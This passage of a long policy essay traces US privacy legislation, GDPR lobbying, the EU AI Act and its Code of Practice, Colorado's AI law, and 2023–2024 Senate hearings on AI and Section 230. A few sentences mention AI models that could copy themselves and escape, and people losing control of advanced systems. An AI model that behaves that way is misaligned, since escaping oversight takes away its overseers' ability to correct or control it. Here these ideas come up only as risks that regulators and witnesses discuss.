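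Each half of the bargain came with conditions that someone objected to. Individuals could sue only from two years after the law took effect, had to notify regulators first, and could recover their actual losses but no fixed sum per violation. Few privacy injuries have an obvious dollar value, so lawyers would often have had little reason to take a case. Maria Cantwell of Washington State, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought this right to sue too weak and would not take up the bill. As a congresswoman in 1993, she had sponsored the encryption export bill that the companies and EFF supported together. The US Chamber of Commerce objected to letting individuals sue at all.

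Preemption was the harder problem. The bill spared Illinois's biometric law and a few other state statutes, but it would have overridden most of a stronger privacy act that California voters had approved in 2020. California's governor, attorney general and privacy agency asked Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed. But companies were willing to accept federal rules in exchange for escaping the patchwork of state laws, which a minimum would have left in place. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53 to 2 in July, with both opponents from California. On 1 September Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, said the bill did not give Californians the protection they already had. The bill never reached the House floor.

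The campaigners also split. CDT, EPIC and Public Knowledge supported the bill as the best they could get, while EFF opposed giving up the states' power to pass stronger laws. Campaigners had split in a similar way over the Clipper chip in 1993, when some would accept a compromise and others would not.

Pierson's account of path dependence fits the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) well. Each new state privacy law made a national rule more valuable to business, but it also gave another group of state officials a law to defend against that rule. California could refuse a deal because it would keep its own law without one. Residents of states with no privacy law had the most to gain from a national rule, but nobody in the negotiation had the power to insist on one for them.

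By the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the main groups stood roughly as follows.

| Group | What it wanted in 2022 | Preferred tool |
|---|---|---|
| Large platforms (Google, Meta) and their trade associations | Section 230 intact; one privacy rule for the whole country | Preemption; enforcement by regulators, without private lawsuits |
| Apple and other makers of encrypted products | No duty to build in access for the police | Litigation on free speech grounds; encryption as the default |
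| Broadband companies (AT&T, Comcast, Verizon) | No common-carrier duties | FCC repeal; preemption of state rules |
| Civil liberties groups (EFF, ACLU, CDT) | Encryption and online speech free of government pressure; stronger privacy | Constitutional lawsuits; privacy law with a private right of action |
| Net neutrality campaigners (Free Press, Public Knowledge, Demand Progress, Fight for the Future) | Limits on the power of broadband firms and, increasingly, of platforms | FCC rules; antitrust law; mass petitions |
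| Children's safety groups and bereaved parents | Safer products, and someone to hold responsible | Duty of care; exceptions to Section 230 |
| FBI, Justice Department and other police agencies | Access to encrypted messages with a warrant | Court orders; conditions on immunity |
| Republican critics of the platforms | Less removal of conservative speech | Loss of immunity for biased moderation; state laws |
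| Democratic critics of the platforms | More removal of harmful material; less data collection | Exceptions to Section 230; FTC enforcement; private lawsuits |
| State officials, above all in California | Freedom to go further than Congress | Federal minimum standards; state regulators |

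## From GDPR to the AI Act in Europe and to state AI laws in America, 2012 to 2026

While a privacy bill stalled in Congress, the European Union passed its own privacy law, GDPR, which American companies had to obey. Several groups that fought over GDPR fought again over the EU's AI Act of 2024, and some of GDPR's wording ended up in an American state law on AI.

### The lobbying over GDPR

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws such as the GDPR. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, each amend the draft and must then agree on one text. The Commission published its GDPR proposal in January 2012, to replace a 1995 data protection directive that each country had applied in its own way.

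Business groups dominated the consultations before the proposal. Yet *The Politics of Datafication* (Hildén, 2019) compared lobbyists' position papers with each version of the law and found that the Commission's draft was closer to what campaigners wanted. BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, had suggested in 2009 that people should be able to have their data erased and to move it to another service, and the Commission adopted both ideas. But the draft gave campaign groups no way to bring collective lawsuits, which was an important win for companies.

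The companies then turned to the Parliament. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green and outspoken privacy advocate, was steering the bill through the civil liberties committee. Members there proposed 3,133 amendments, Agence Europe reported in *Vote postponed after 3133 personal data amendments introduced* (2013). That was almost four times as many as an earlier package of five telecoms directives received, according to Iptegrity's *EU data privacy law gets a whopping 3133 amendments*.

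Max Schrems, an Austrian law student who was already pursuing complaints against Facebook, noticed that some amendments matched leaked lobbying papers word for word. He and other activists built a website, LobbyPlag, to compare the texts. Hastings (2013) reported in *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'* that between 22% and 25% of the amendments from three British members came from proposals by Amazon, eBay and credit companies. Members on the left copied too, mostly from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and its Dutch member Bits of Freedom. LobbyPlag rated 1,263 of the amendments as weakening privacy, 943 as strengthening it and 953 as neutral. Campaigners did the rating, so these totals are only a rough guide.

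One of the copied passages concerned pseudonymous data, in which a code replaces a person's name. Members of several committees proposed the same definition, identical to one from the American Chamber of Commerce. Lobbyists wanted lighter rules for such data, but a coded medical record may still contain a postcode, a date of birth and a rare diagnosis, which can be enough to identify the patient. The Parliament accepted a version of the idea, but the final law did not include a separate category for pseudonymous data. Hildén ran the Parliament's finished text through plagiarism software and found few long passages from the leaked papers, so the copying influenced individual members more than it influenced the law.

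In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much data the agency was obtaining from American internet companies. The companies' lobbyists complained that people now associated them with spying. Hildén describes a study of 103 participants in the debate, which found that GDPR's opponents were the larger and more closely connected group before June 2013 and its supporters were afterwards. That October the committee approved its text by 49 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. According to the European Commission's *Data Protection reform makes headway* (2013), members had merged 3,999 amendments into 104 compromises and raised the maximum fine from 2% of a company's worldwide turnover to 5%. Out-Law News (2014) reported that the full Parliament approved the text by 621 votes to 10 the following March.

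The Snowden affair changed the national governments' position much less. When the Parliament and the Council disagreed on wording, the Council usually won. The governments also added the "risk-based approach" that the American Chamber of Commerce and others had lobbied for, in which a company's duties depend on how much danger its use of data creates. For example, a company must tell its customers about a data leak only if the leak is likely to put them at high risk. The EU adopted the law in April 2016 and settled on the 4% maximum fine, or €20 million if that is higher.

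Businesses were divided throughout the debate over GDPR. In *Choosing lobbying sides*, Atikcan and Chalmers found that a firm's main line of business best explained which side it took, and that finance and retail firms had the most reason to oppose the law. European telephone companies strongly supported applying it to foreign firms because they competed with American companies.

### What people concluded from GDPR

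Officials in Brussels concluded that the EU could set rules for the whole world. GDPR binds foreign companies that serve Europeans, and its fines are based on worldwide turnover, so even a firm with few European customers can face a large fine. Many companies also find it cheaper to run one system than two. Microsoft and Apple applied GDPR's privacy rules worldwide, according to *Why GDPR Reform Isn't Enough*, published by ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open markets. Supporters call this the Brussels effect. Other countries passed similar laws, partly so that European companies could keep sending them data.

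GDPR's effect outside Europe has limits, since companies can adopt as few EU rules as possible instead of adopting them everywhere. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?* compared European and American news sites and found that the American sites were less likely to cut back tracking or add consent requests.

Critics concluded that EU rules burden small firms most, although the Commission had promoted GDPR as a relief for them. It estimated in 2013 that replacing 28 national laws with one would save businesses €2.3 billion a year, and it promised that a corner bakery would not face the same rules as a multinational data company.

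The broadest evidence for GDPR's critics comes from *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022). It uses company accounts from 61 countries to compare industries that sold much of their output to the EU with industries that sold little, before and after 2018. It estimates that GDPR cut exposed firms' profits by 8% on average and their sales by 2%. Profits fell by almost twice the average at small technology companies but did not change significantly at large ones. Since profits fell much more than sales, the likely cause was the cost of complying rather than a loss of customers.

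These estimates have weaknesses. The researchers knew how much each industry in each country sold to the EU, but not how much each firm did. They had only two years of good data after the law took effect, and their database contains too few small, young firms, which the argument is about. The bank Citi funded the work.

Other research suggests that some of the harm was temporary. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, sites cut their use of suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so the market became 17% more concentrated. By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall, though they lasted among advertising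 suppliers. The study of news sites found fewer page views per user in Europe but no fall in the amount or quality of new articles, and European sites survived as often as American ones.

Yun (2024) reviewed the research and concluded that compliance costs fall disproportionately on smaller firms. That seems right, because a small firm needs much the same legal advice as a large one but has less revenue to pay for it. The claim that GDPR permanently strengthened the largest companies is well supported only for the advertising industry. Large companies still cite the burden on small firms. Amazon, whose wording had appeared in the 2013 amendments, opened *GDPR's economic footprint* (2025) with an old prediction that small European companies would each spend an average of $550,000 on compliance.

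### What the AI Act took from earlier law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and leaves most other uses alone.

Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, describes the risk-based approach as common to GDPR, the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 and the AI Act. He also traces it back to laws on the environment, health and safety, so GDPR was not its only source. Much of the AI Act's system for high-risk uses comes from product safety law. The maker of a hiring system, like the maker of a lift, must show that the product meets set requirements before putting a CE mark on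 it.

Data protection law influenced other parts of the AI Act more clearly. The EU based the Act partly on the treaty article about personal data. Public bodies, banks and insurers that use certain high-risk systems must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, and they can build on the assessment that GDPR already requires. Like GDPR, the Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. GDPR took its turnover-based fines from competition law. The maximum fine is 4% of turnover under GDPR, 6% under the Digital Services Act and, under the AI Act, 7% for banned uses and 3% for most other violations.

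### How "systemic risk" moved from platforms to AI models

The phrase "systemic risk" came from finance, where it means the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. The EU first applied it to technology companies in the Digital Services Act, which updates a law from 2000. Under the 2000 law, a website was not liable for what its users posted until it learned that something was illegal, a rule that the American court rejected in *Zeran*. The Digital Services Act keeps that rule and adds duties for the biggest platforms. *Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, 2024) sorts the companies' efforts to influence the act into five kinds: meeting officials, building coalitions, mobilising users, public relations and funding research. It notes that American platforms may have less influence in Europe than European firms because they employ fewer people there.

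The AI Act used the phrase for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. These models were not in the Commission's first draft.

| | Digital Services Act (2022) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Very large online platforms and search engines | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Threshold | 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population | Capabilities matching the most advanced models; the law presumes them if training took more than 10^25 operations |
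| Risks covered | Illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children | Risks specific to highly capable models that affect the EU market through their reach, or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society |
| Main duties | Assess risks at least yearly, reduce them, pay for an outside audit | Test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |

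An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A chip that performs a million billion of them a second would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25, and ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days. The European Commission estimated in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that training on that scale cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were doing it. Computation is easy to count and can be estimated before training starts, but it measures danger only indirectly, since better methods let developers build equally capable models with less. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, and it must revise the threshold when technology changes. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

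The thresholds reflect different ideas about the source of risk. The Digital Services Act singles out platforms with many users, while the AI Act can treat a model with few customers as a systemic risk if it is capable enough. Palumbo thinks the two laws' definitions of systemic risk still overlap heavily, because a phrase as broad as "society as a whole" can include almost anything. So people who worried about discrimination and people who worried about biological weapons could both rely on the AI Act's definition.

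### Digital rights groups, AI safety groups and the Code of Practice

EDRi and BEUC drew on their experience of GDPR when they campaigned on the AI Act. In November 2021 EDRi, the international digital rights group Access Now and more than a hundred other organisations published a joint statement asking for an AI law centred on fundamental rights, with bans on facial recognition in public places, assessments of the effect on people's rights, and a way for individuals to complain. BEUC campaigned for consumers' rights at the same time. The groups won the right to complain and a limited duty to assess effects on rights, but police forces obtained wide exceptions to the restrictions on facial recognition.

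The groups concerned with catastrophic risk were mostly new to Brussels. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, argued from 2021 that the draft AI Act regulated particular uses and missed the general-purpose models behind them. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made this argument much easier to explain. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves. France in particular wanted to protect Mistral, a young French AI company. Digital rights groups and AI safety groups both opposed the proposal, for different reasons, and in December the negotiators agreed on binding duties, with heavier ones for models that pose systemic risk.

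They disagreed over what those duties should cover. The AI Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote with help from almost a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups. One of the experts was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known people warning of catastrophic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they are obeying the law.

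The first drafts listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. The third draft, in March 2025, required companies to assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights onto a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. The Brussels office of CDT, the American civil liberties group, was among those that objected, and members of the Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission.

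The text of the AI Act gave both sides an argument about whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models. Discrimination is not specific to them, since a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate, whereas only a very capable model is likely to help someone design a weapon. But the definition also names fundamental rights, and a biased model can affect far more people than a simple program can. If thousands of employers build hiring tools on the same model, applicants may meet the same bias wherever they apply.

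The final Code of Practice, published in July 2025, kept the four mandatory risks. It also requires companies to look for other systemic risks and to consider fundamental rights in doing so. A company must therefore always assess whether its model could help make a biological weapon, but it decides for itself, under the Commission's supervision, whether discrimination by its model amounts to a systemic risk. The outcome was a clear win for the AI safety groups. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

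### Colorado copies the template

In the United States, legislators who had written state privacy laws were often the first to write general AI bills. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, sponsored his state's 2022 privacy law and then an AI bill that passed the state senate in 2024 and 2025 but did not become law. In Texas, Giovanni Capriglione sponsored a privacy law in 2023 and an AI law in 2025. In Colorado, Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored the 2021 privacy law and the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which supporters presented as the first comprehensive AI law in the country.

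Colorado's privacy law borrowed heavily from GDPR, including a phrase about automated decisions with "legal or similarly significant" effects. The Colorado AI Act of 2024 used nearly the same words. The table below compares GDPR with the 2024 act and the law that replaced it in 2026.

| | GDPR | Colorado AI Act (2024) | Replacement law (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions on jobs, loans, housing, health care and the like in which AI is a substantial factor | Much the same decisions, where a tool that processes personal data materially influences them |
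| Preventing harm | Assessment before high-risk uses of data | Duty of care against discrimination; risk management programme; yearly impact assessment | All three dropped |
| Explanation | Notice, with information about the logic involved | Notice beforehand; reasons for an unfavourable decision | Disclosure to the person affected |
| Correcting wrong data | Yes | Yes, after an unfavourable decision | Yes, after an unfavourable decision |
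| Review by a human | Yes | Yes, where technically feasible | In some cases |
| Enforcement | Regulators; individuals can also sue | State attorney general only | State attorney general only |

The duty of care, which came from American law, required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by an algorithm. Europe's AI Act has no such general duty, but like Colorado's law, it divides responsibility between the company that makes a system and the company that uses it. Like Rodriguez's earlier privacy law, the 2024 law gave individuals no right to sue. It also exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from some duties if they did not train the system on their own data, a concession to the argument about small firms.

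The exemption did not satisfy critics. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 while expressing reservations, and technology companies and business groups spent two years trying to change it. Legislators postponed the law's start from February 2026 to the end of June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. In April 2026 xAI, which had signed only the safety part of the European Code of Practice, sued over the Colorado law's discrimination rules, arguing that they violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to join the case.

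Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* lists Rodriguez as a sponsor. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) also notes that the new law drops a duty to report to the attorney general and exempts many of the industries most likely to use such tools. It keeps the rights to correct data and ask for a human reviewer. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Because it covers only tools that process personal data, it is closer to a privacy law than its predecessor was. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) describes this change as making the law narrower and more practical.

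The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links Colorado's retreat to worries about overregulation that also appeared in President Trump's campaign against state AI laws and in the EU's decision to delay the AI Act. The EU agreed to the delay in the same month that Polis signed the Colorado law, so the agreement itself cannot explain much of what Colorado did. But the Commission had proposed the delay six months earlier.

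### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission made that proposal in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several laws. One part would loosen GDPR, for example by making it easier for companies to train AI on personal data and requiring them to report fewer data breaches to regulators. The other would delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses. The Commission argued that Europe's rules were too complicated, especially for smaller companies. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had made a similar case in a widely read 2024 report on competitiveness.

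Some politicians had moved in the same direction. In 2013 the EU's justice commissioner thanked Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, for his work on GDPR. By 2021 Voss was complaining of "Europe's obsession with data protection", and he later helped negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament's main centre-right group.

The opponents were largely GDPR's old defenders. EDRi, Access Now and noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded in 2017, campaigned against the package, and more than a hundred organisations asked the Commission to stop it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, had publicised the copied amendments in *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013). In January 2026 it and the German group LobbyControl similarly compared the Commission's proposals, article by article, with the positions of large technology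 companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026) reports their conclusion that the companies had shaped the package. However, matching positions are weaker evidence of influence than copied sentences, and several governments and European manufacturers had also asked for a delay.

The Parliament and the Council took up the AI half first. They agreed on it in May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk uses as December 2027 and August 2028, which had been August 2026 and August 2027. The delay did not cover the duties for models with systemic risk. Those had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The digital rights groups therefore had to wait longer for the rules on hiring, credit and policing that they had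 worked for since 2021, while the rules the AI safety groups had wanted stayed on schedule.

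## Congress in 2023 and 2024: AI as a second chance after social media

In May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law opened a series of hearings on AI. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, was trying to pass KOSA, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had wanted to put conditions on platforms' legal immunity since 2019. By September 2024 they had held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI".

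| Date | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Rules for AI | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) |
| 25 July 2023 | Principles for regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
| 12 September 2023 | Legislation | Brad Smith (Microsoft), William Dally (Nvidia), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
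| 10 January 2024 | Journalism | Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Roger Lynch (Condé Nast), Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York) |
| 16 April 2024 | Election deepfakes | David Scanlan (New Hampshire's secretary of state), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media) |
| 17 September 2024 | Insiders' views | Helen Toner (formerly on OpenAI's board), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), David Evan Harris (formerly Meta) |

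The two hearings in early 2024 continued disputes that had begun with search engines and social networks. Publishers wanted technology companies to pay for news, and senators worried about fakes that could mislead voters. In New Hampshire, Scanlan's state, robocalls had just used a cloned voice of President Biden to tell Democrats not to vote in the January primary.

### What thirteen senators asked on 16 May 2023

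Blumenthal opened the first hearing by playing an AI-generated speech, in an imitation of his voice, about the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and biased algorithms. Software had cloned his voice from his Senate speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words when he asked it how he would open the hearing. The imitation worked because he had been talking about those subjects for years.

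Thirteen senators then questioned the witnesses. The table classifies the first question each senator asked, as recorded in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). A question counts as inherited if Congress had already argued over its subject in connection with the internet before ChatGPT, and as AI-specific if it concerns how to build, test, license or control AI models.

| Senator | First question | Subject |
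|---|---|---|
| **Inherited** | | |
| Josh Hawley (R) | Could someone use models that predict public opinion to sway voters? | Elections |
| Dick Durbin (D) | What has Section 230 taught us that applies to AI? | Section 230 |
| Marsha Blackburn (R) | Who owns a song that AI writes in an artist's style? | Copyright |
| Amy Klobuchar (D) | What will OpenAI do about false information on polling places? | Elections |
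| Lindsey Graham (R) | Should people harmed by AI be able to sue, as they cannot sue social media companies? | Section 230 |
| Mazie Hirono (D) | Which requests does OpenAI consider harmful? | Moderation |
| Alex Padilla (D) | How do the companies serve people who do not speak English? | Moderation and bias |
| Peter Welch (D) | What are the dangers of a new agency for social media and AI? | Platform regulation |
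| **AI-specific** | | |
| Richard Blumenthal (D) | Should independent laboratories test models and publish scorecards? | Testing |
| Chris Coons (D) | Should developers give a model written principles instead of training it on examples of harm? | Training |
| John Kennedy (R) | Which rules would you write if someone might use AI to kill us all? | Catastrophic risk |
| Jon Ossoff (D) | What exactly should a law on AI cover? | Capability thresholds |
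| Cory Booker (D) | Should Congress plan for a specialised AI agency? | Licensing and oversight |

That makes eight inherited questions and five AI-specific ones, though some could be classified differently. Blackburn's is a close call, and it counts as inherited because copyright was an internet dispute long before ChatGPT. She reminded Altman of Napster, the file-sharing service launched in 1999. Graham and Hirono both moved on to licensing, and Graham ended by recommending an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Classifying their questions as AI-specific for that reason would make the count six inherited and seven AI-specific. Nobody began with children or privacy, though Ossoff later raised both.

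The older fights more clearly influenced why senators wanted to act. Blumenthal, Durbin, Graham, Coons, Padilla and Booker presented social media as a failure that AI policy should not repeat. Durbin said the government's inclination with online platforms had been to "get out of the way", and that he was not sure he liked the outcome. Graham described a mother who complains three times that bullies are using an app to torment her child, gets no answer, and cannot sue after the child's suicide.

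Altman accepted much of this but told Klobuchar that "this is not social media". He said that someone using ChatGPT works alone with a tool and can check the result or ask for another before anything spreads. He also told Hawley and Ossoff that OpenAI did not depend on advertising and so had no reason to keep people using its product. But when Booker asked whether OpenAI might ever sell advertisements, Altman answered, "I wouldn't say never", so this part of the contrast relied on a business model that could change.

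The most serious dangers came up mainly because the witnesses raised them. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman responded by discussing jobs. Marcus said he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear and pointed out that Altman had not said what it was. Altman then said he feared that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

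When Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape. Kennedy asked him to send the details, then asked whether he would be qualified to run the agency and whether he made a lot of money. Near the end of the hearing, Marcus said they had hardly discussed long-term risks. Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks and thought this was appropriate, but he also wanted Congress to discuss future systems.

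IBM and OpenAI also wanted different rules. IBM's Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI, and told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary. But she said IBM had long favoured making legal protection depend on reasonable care, a position consistent with its support for FOSTA, the 2018 law that narrowed Section 230. Altman, whose company had no such history, asked for licences for the most capable models.

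Hawley distrusted agencies, saying that the industries they regulate usually capture them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, and proposed a federal private right of action for anyone harmed by AI. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade and that existing law had gaps, for example on mass-produced misinformation. Blumenthal suggested combining a duty of care with Hawley's right to sue. Both tools had been central to the fights over children's safety and privacy.

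### Two hearings about catastrophic risk

On 25 July 2023 the same subcommittee heard three witnesses, who devoted much of their testimony to dangers that social media had never posed. Amodei, whose company Anthropic develops the Claude models, warned that within two or three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Anthropic had studied this risk with biosecurity specialists. He called for security at every stage from chips to finished models, and for tests that a model must pass before release.

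Bengio, who later helped write Europe's code of practice, worried that people could lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves. Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, proposed that regulators force companies to withdraw any system that broke the rules. The same remedy would apply to an old internet harm, such as libel, and a new catastrophic one, such as helping terrorists build a biological weapon.

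The September 2024 hearing went further because its witnesses had inside experience of the companies. Toner had been on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, days before he returned. She said many people in the leading companies considered human-level AI a serious near-term goal, and some of them thought it could lead to human extinction. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told senators that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. He also said OpenAI's newest system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

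Blumenthal and Hawley ran both hearings, and their interest in social media had not declined, but they had called different witnesses. The comparison with May 2023 suggests that senators who had been in the platform fights could readily take up catastrophic risk when someone raised it. It also suggests that they depended on people from outside those fights to raise it, since most of the witnesses who did were AI researchers or had worked for AI companies. Harris was a partial exception, because he had worked on elections and misinformation at Facebook before he turned to AI.

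### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In September 2023, a few days before their third hearing, the two senators published a one-page framework for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or systems for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. The body could audit companies and would work with state attorneys general.

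Under the framework, people could sue when AI breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused other harm that courts recognise, and Congress would make clear that Section 230 did not protect AI companies. The framework also called for export controls on advanced models and chips, disclosure of training data, and strict limits on generative AI for children.

In effect, the senators combined the licensing that Altman and Graham had favoured in May with the lawsuits that Hawley preferred to an agency. Lawsuits work for harms with an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay, and the threat of being sued may make a company careful. But compensation comes too late for mass deaths, and no company could pay for them. Licensing applies before a system is released, though it depends on regulators who know what to test for. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, had warned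 in May that companies would "run circles" around an agency without money and scientists.

The U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the official record of the 12 September hearing, includes written answers from the witnesses. Smith, speaking for Microsoft, endorsed licensing for advanced models. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, dismissed uncontrollable general intelligence as science fiction. Hartzog, a privacy scholar, drew on long experience with data protection to argue that disclosure rules and ethical principles were half measures and that legislators should restrict how companies design AI. The senators did not turn the whole framework into a bill in that Congress, but they had already introduced one piece of it, on Section 230.

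### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Section 230 bars treating a website as the publisher of information supplied by another "information content provider," defined as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. The law therefore generally protects a forum that hosts a libel written by a user. At the May hearing, Marcus mentioned a chatbot that had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. No user had written that accusation, so the company behind the model looks at least partly responsible for developing it.

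Justice Neil Gorsuch had made a similar suggestion from the bench in February 2023, during a case about YouTube's recommendations. Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, also thought it did not protect chatbots. The lawyer Jess Miers disagreed, arguing that ChatGPT was close to a search engine or autocomplete, which respond to what a user types. Others thought the answer depended on how someone had used the tool. No court had ruled on the question. Altman told Graham that Section 230 was not the right framework and that he did not think OpenAI was claiming its protection.

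Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to settle the question by statute. Senator Hawley's office announced their bill on 14 June in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), which gave deepfakes, lifelike false images of real people, as an example of the harm. The two-page bill, the U.S. Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934*, would have removed an online service's Section 230 immunity from any civil claim or criminal charge, under federal or state law, if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision" of generative AI by the service. It would have kept a separate protection for removing objectionable material in good faith.

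The bill created no right to sue, so a plaintiff would still have needed a claim under existing law, such as libel, and would have had to prove it. If Cox and Wyden were right that Section 230 never covered a model's own output, the bill would have changed little for chatbots beyond removing uncertainty. Its larger effect would have been on websites that carried users' posts and also used AI.

In June 2023 Hawley told Axios that he expected rich and influential corporations to "circle the wagons", as they had against bills on social media (*Scoop*, 2023). He also doubted that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, would bring an AI bill to the floor, given what had happened to those earlier bills. According to ProPublica's *S.1993*, the bill went to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, with no later action listed. Hawley and Blumenthal ran a Judiciary subcommittee and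 had no control over Commerce, where Ted Cruz of Texas was the senior Republican.

On 13 December 2023 Hawley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a measure without a recorded vote if no member objects. Cruz objected. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023), he argued that no committee had considered the bill, that the United States had to stay ahead in AI, and that Congress should reform Section 230 instead of simply removing it. Hawley answered that he only wanted to "open up the courtroom doors" to parents.

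Senator Hawley argued for his AI bill almost entirely by pointing to social media, as his office's *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023) shows. He accused the companies of censoring people they disliked under a government subsidy, meaning Section 230. Senator Cruz had made the same complaint about censorship for years, and Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* called his objection to the bill "a bit of a surprise". Neither party nor past positions on Section 230 would have predicted his objection. Cruz agreed that Section 230 was too broad, but he feared that heavy regulation would stifle innovation in AI.

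### The letter against the bill

Two days before Cruz objected, a coalition of fourteen organisations wrote to Senate leaders against the bill. TechFreedom, a Washington group that favours light regulation, organised the letter, according to Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User Generated Content at Risk* attributes the timing to Hawley's plan to "hotline" the bill, meaning that party leaders would ask every senator's office whether it objected.

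The copy published by the R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, lists ten of the fourteen signatories, and the CCIA (2023) copy lists all of them. The signatories divide roughly as follows.

| Type of group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Civil liberties | ACLU, CDT, EFF, Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression |
| Free-market and conservative | Americans for Prosperity, Competitive Enterprise Institute, R Street Institute, Taxpayers Protection Alliance, TechFreedom |
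| Technology trade associations | CCIA, Chamber of Progress, Software & Information Industry Association |
| Other | Association of Research Libraries, Copia Institute |

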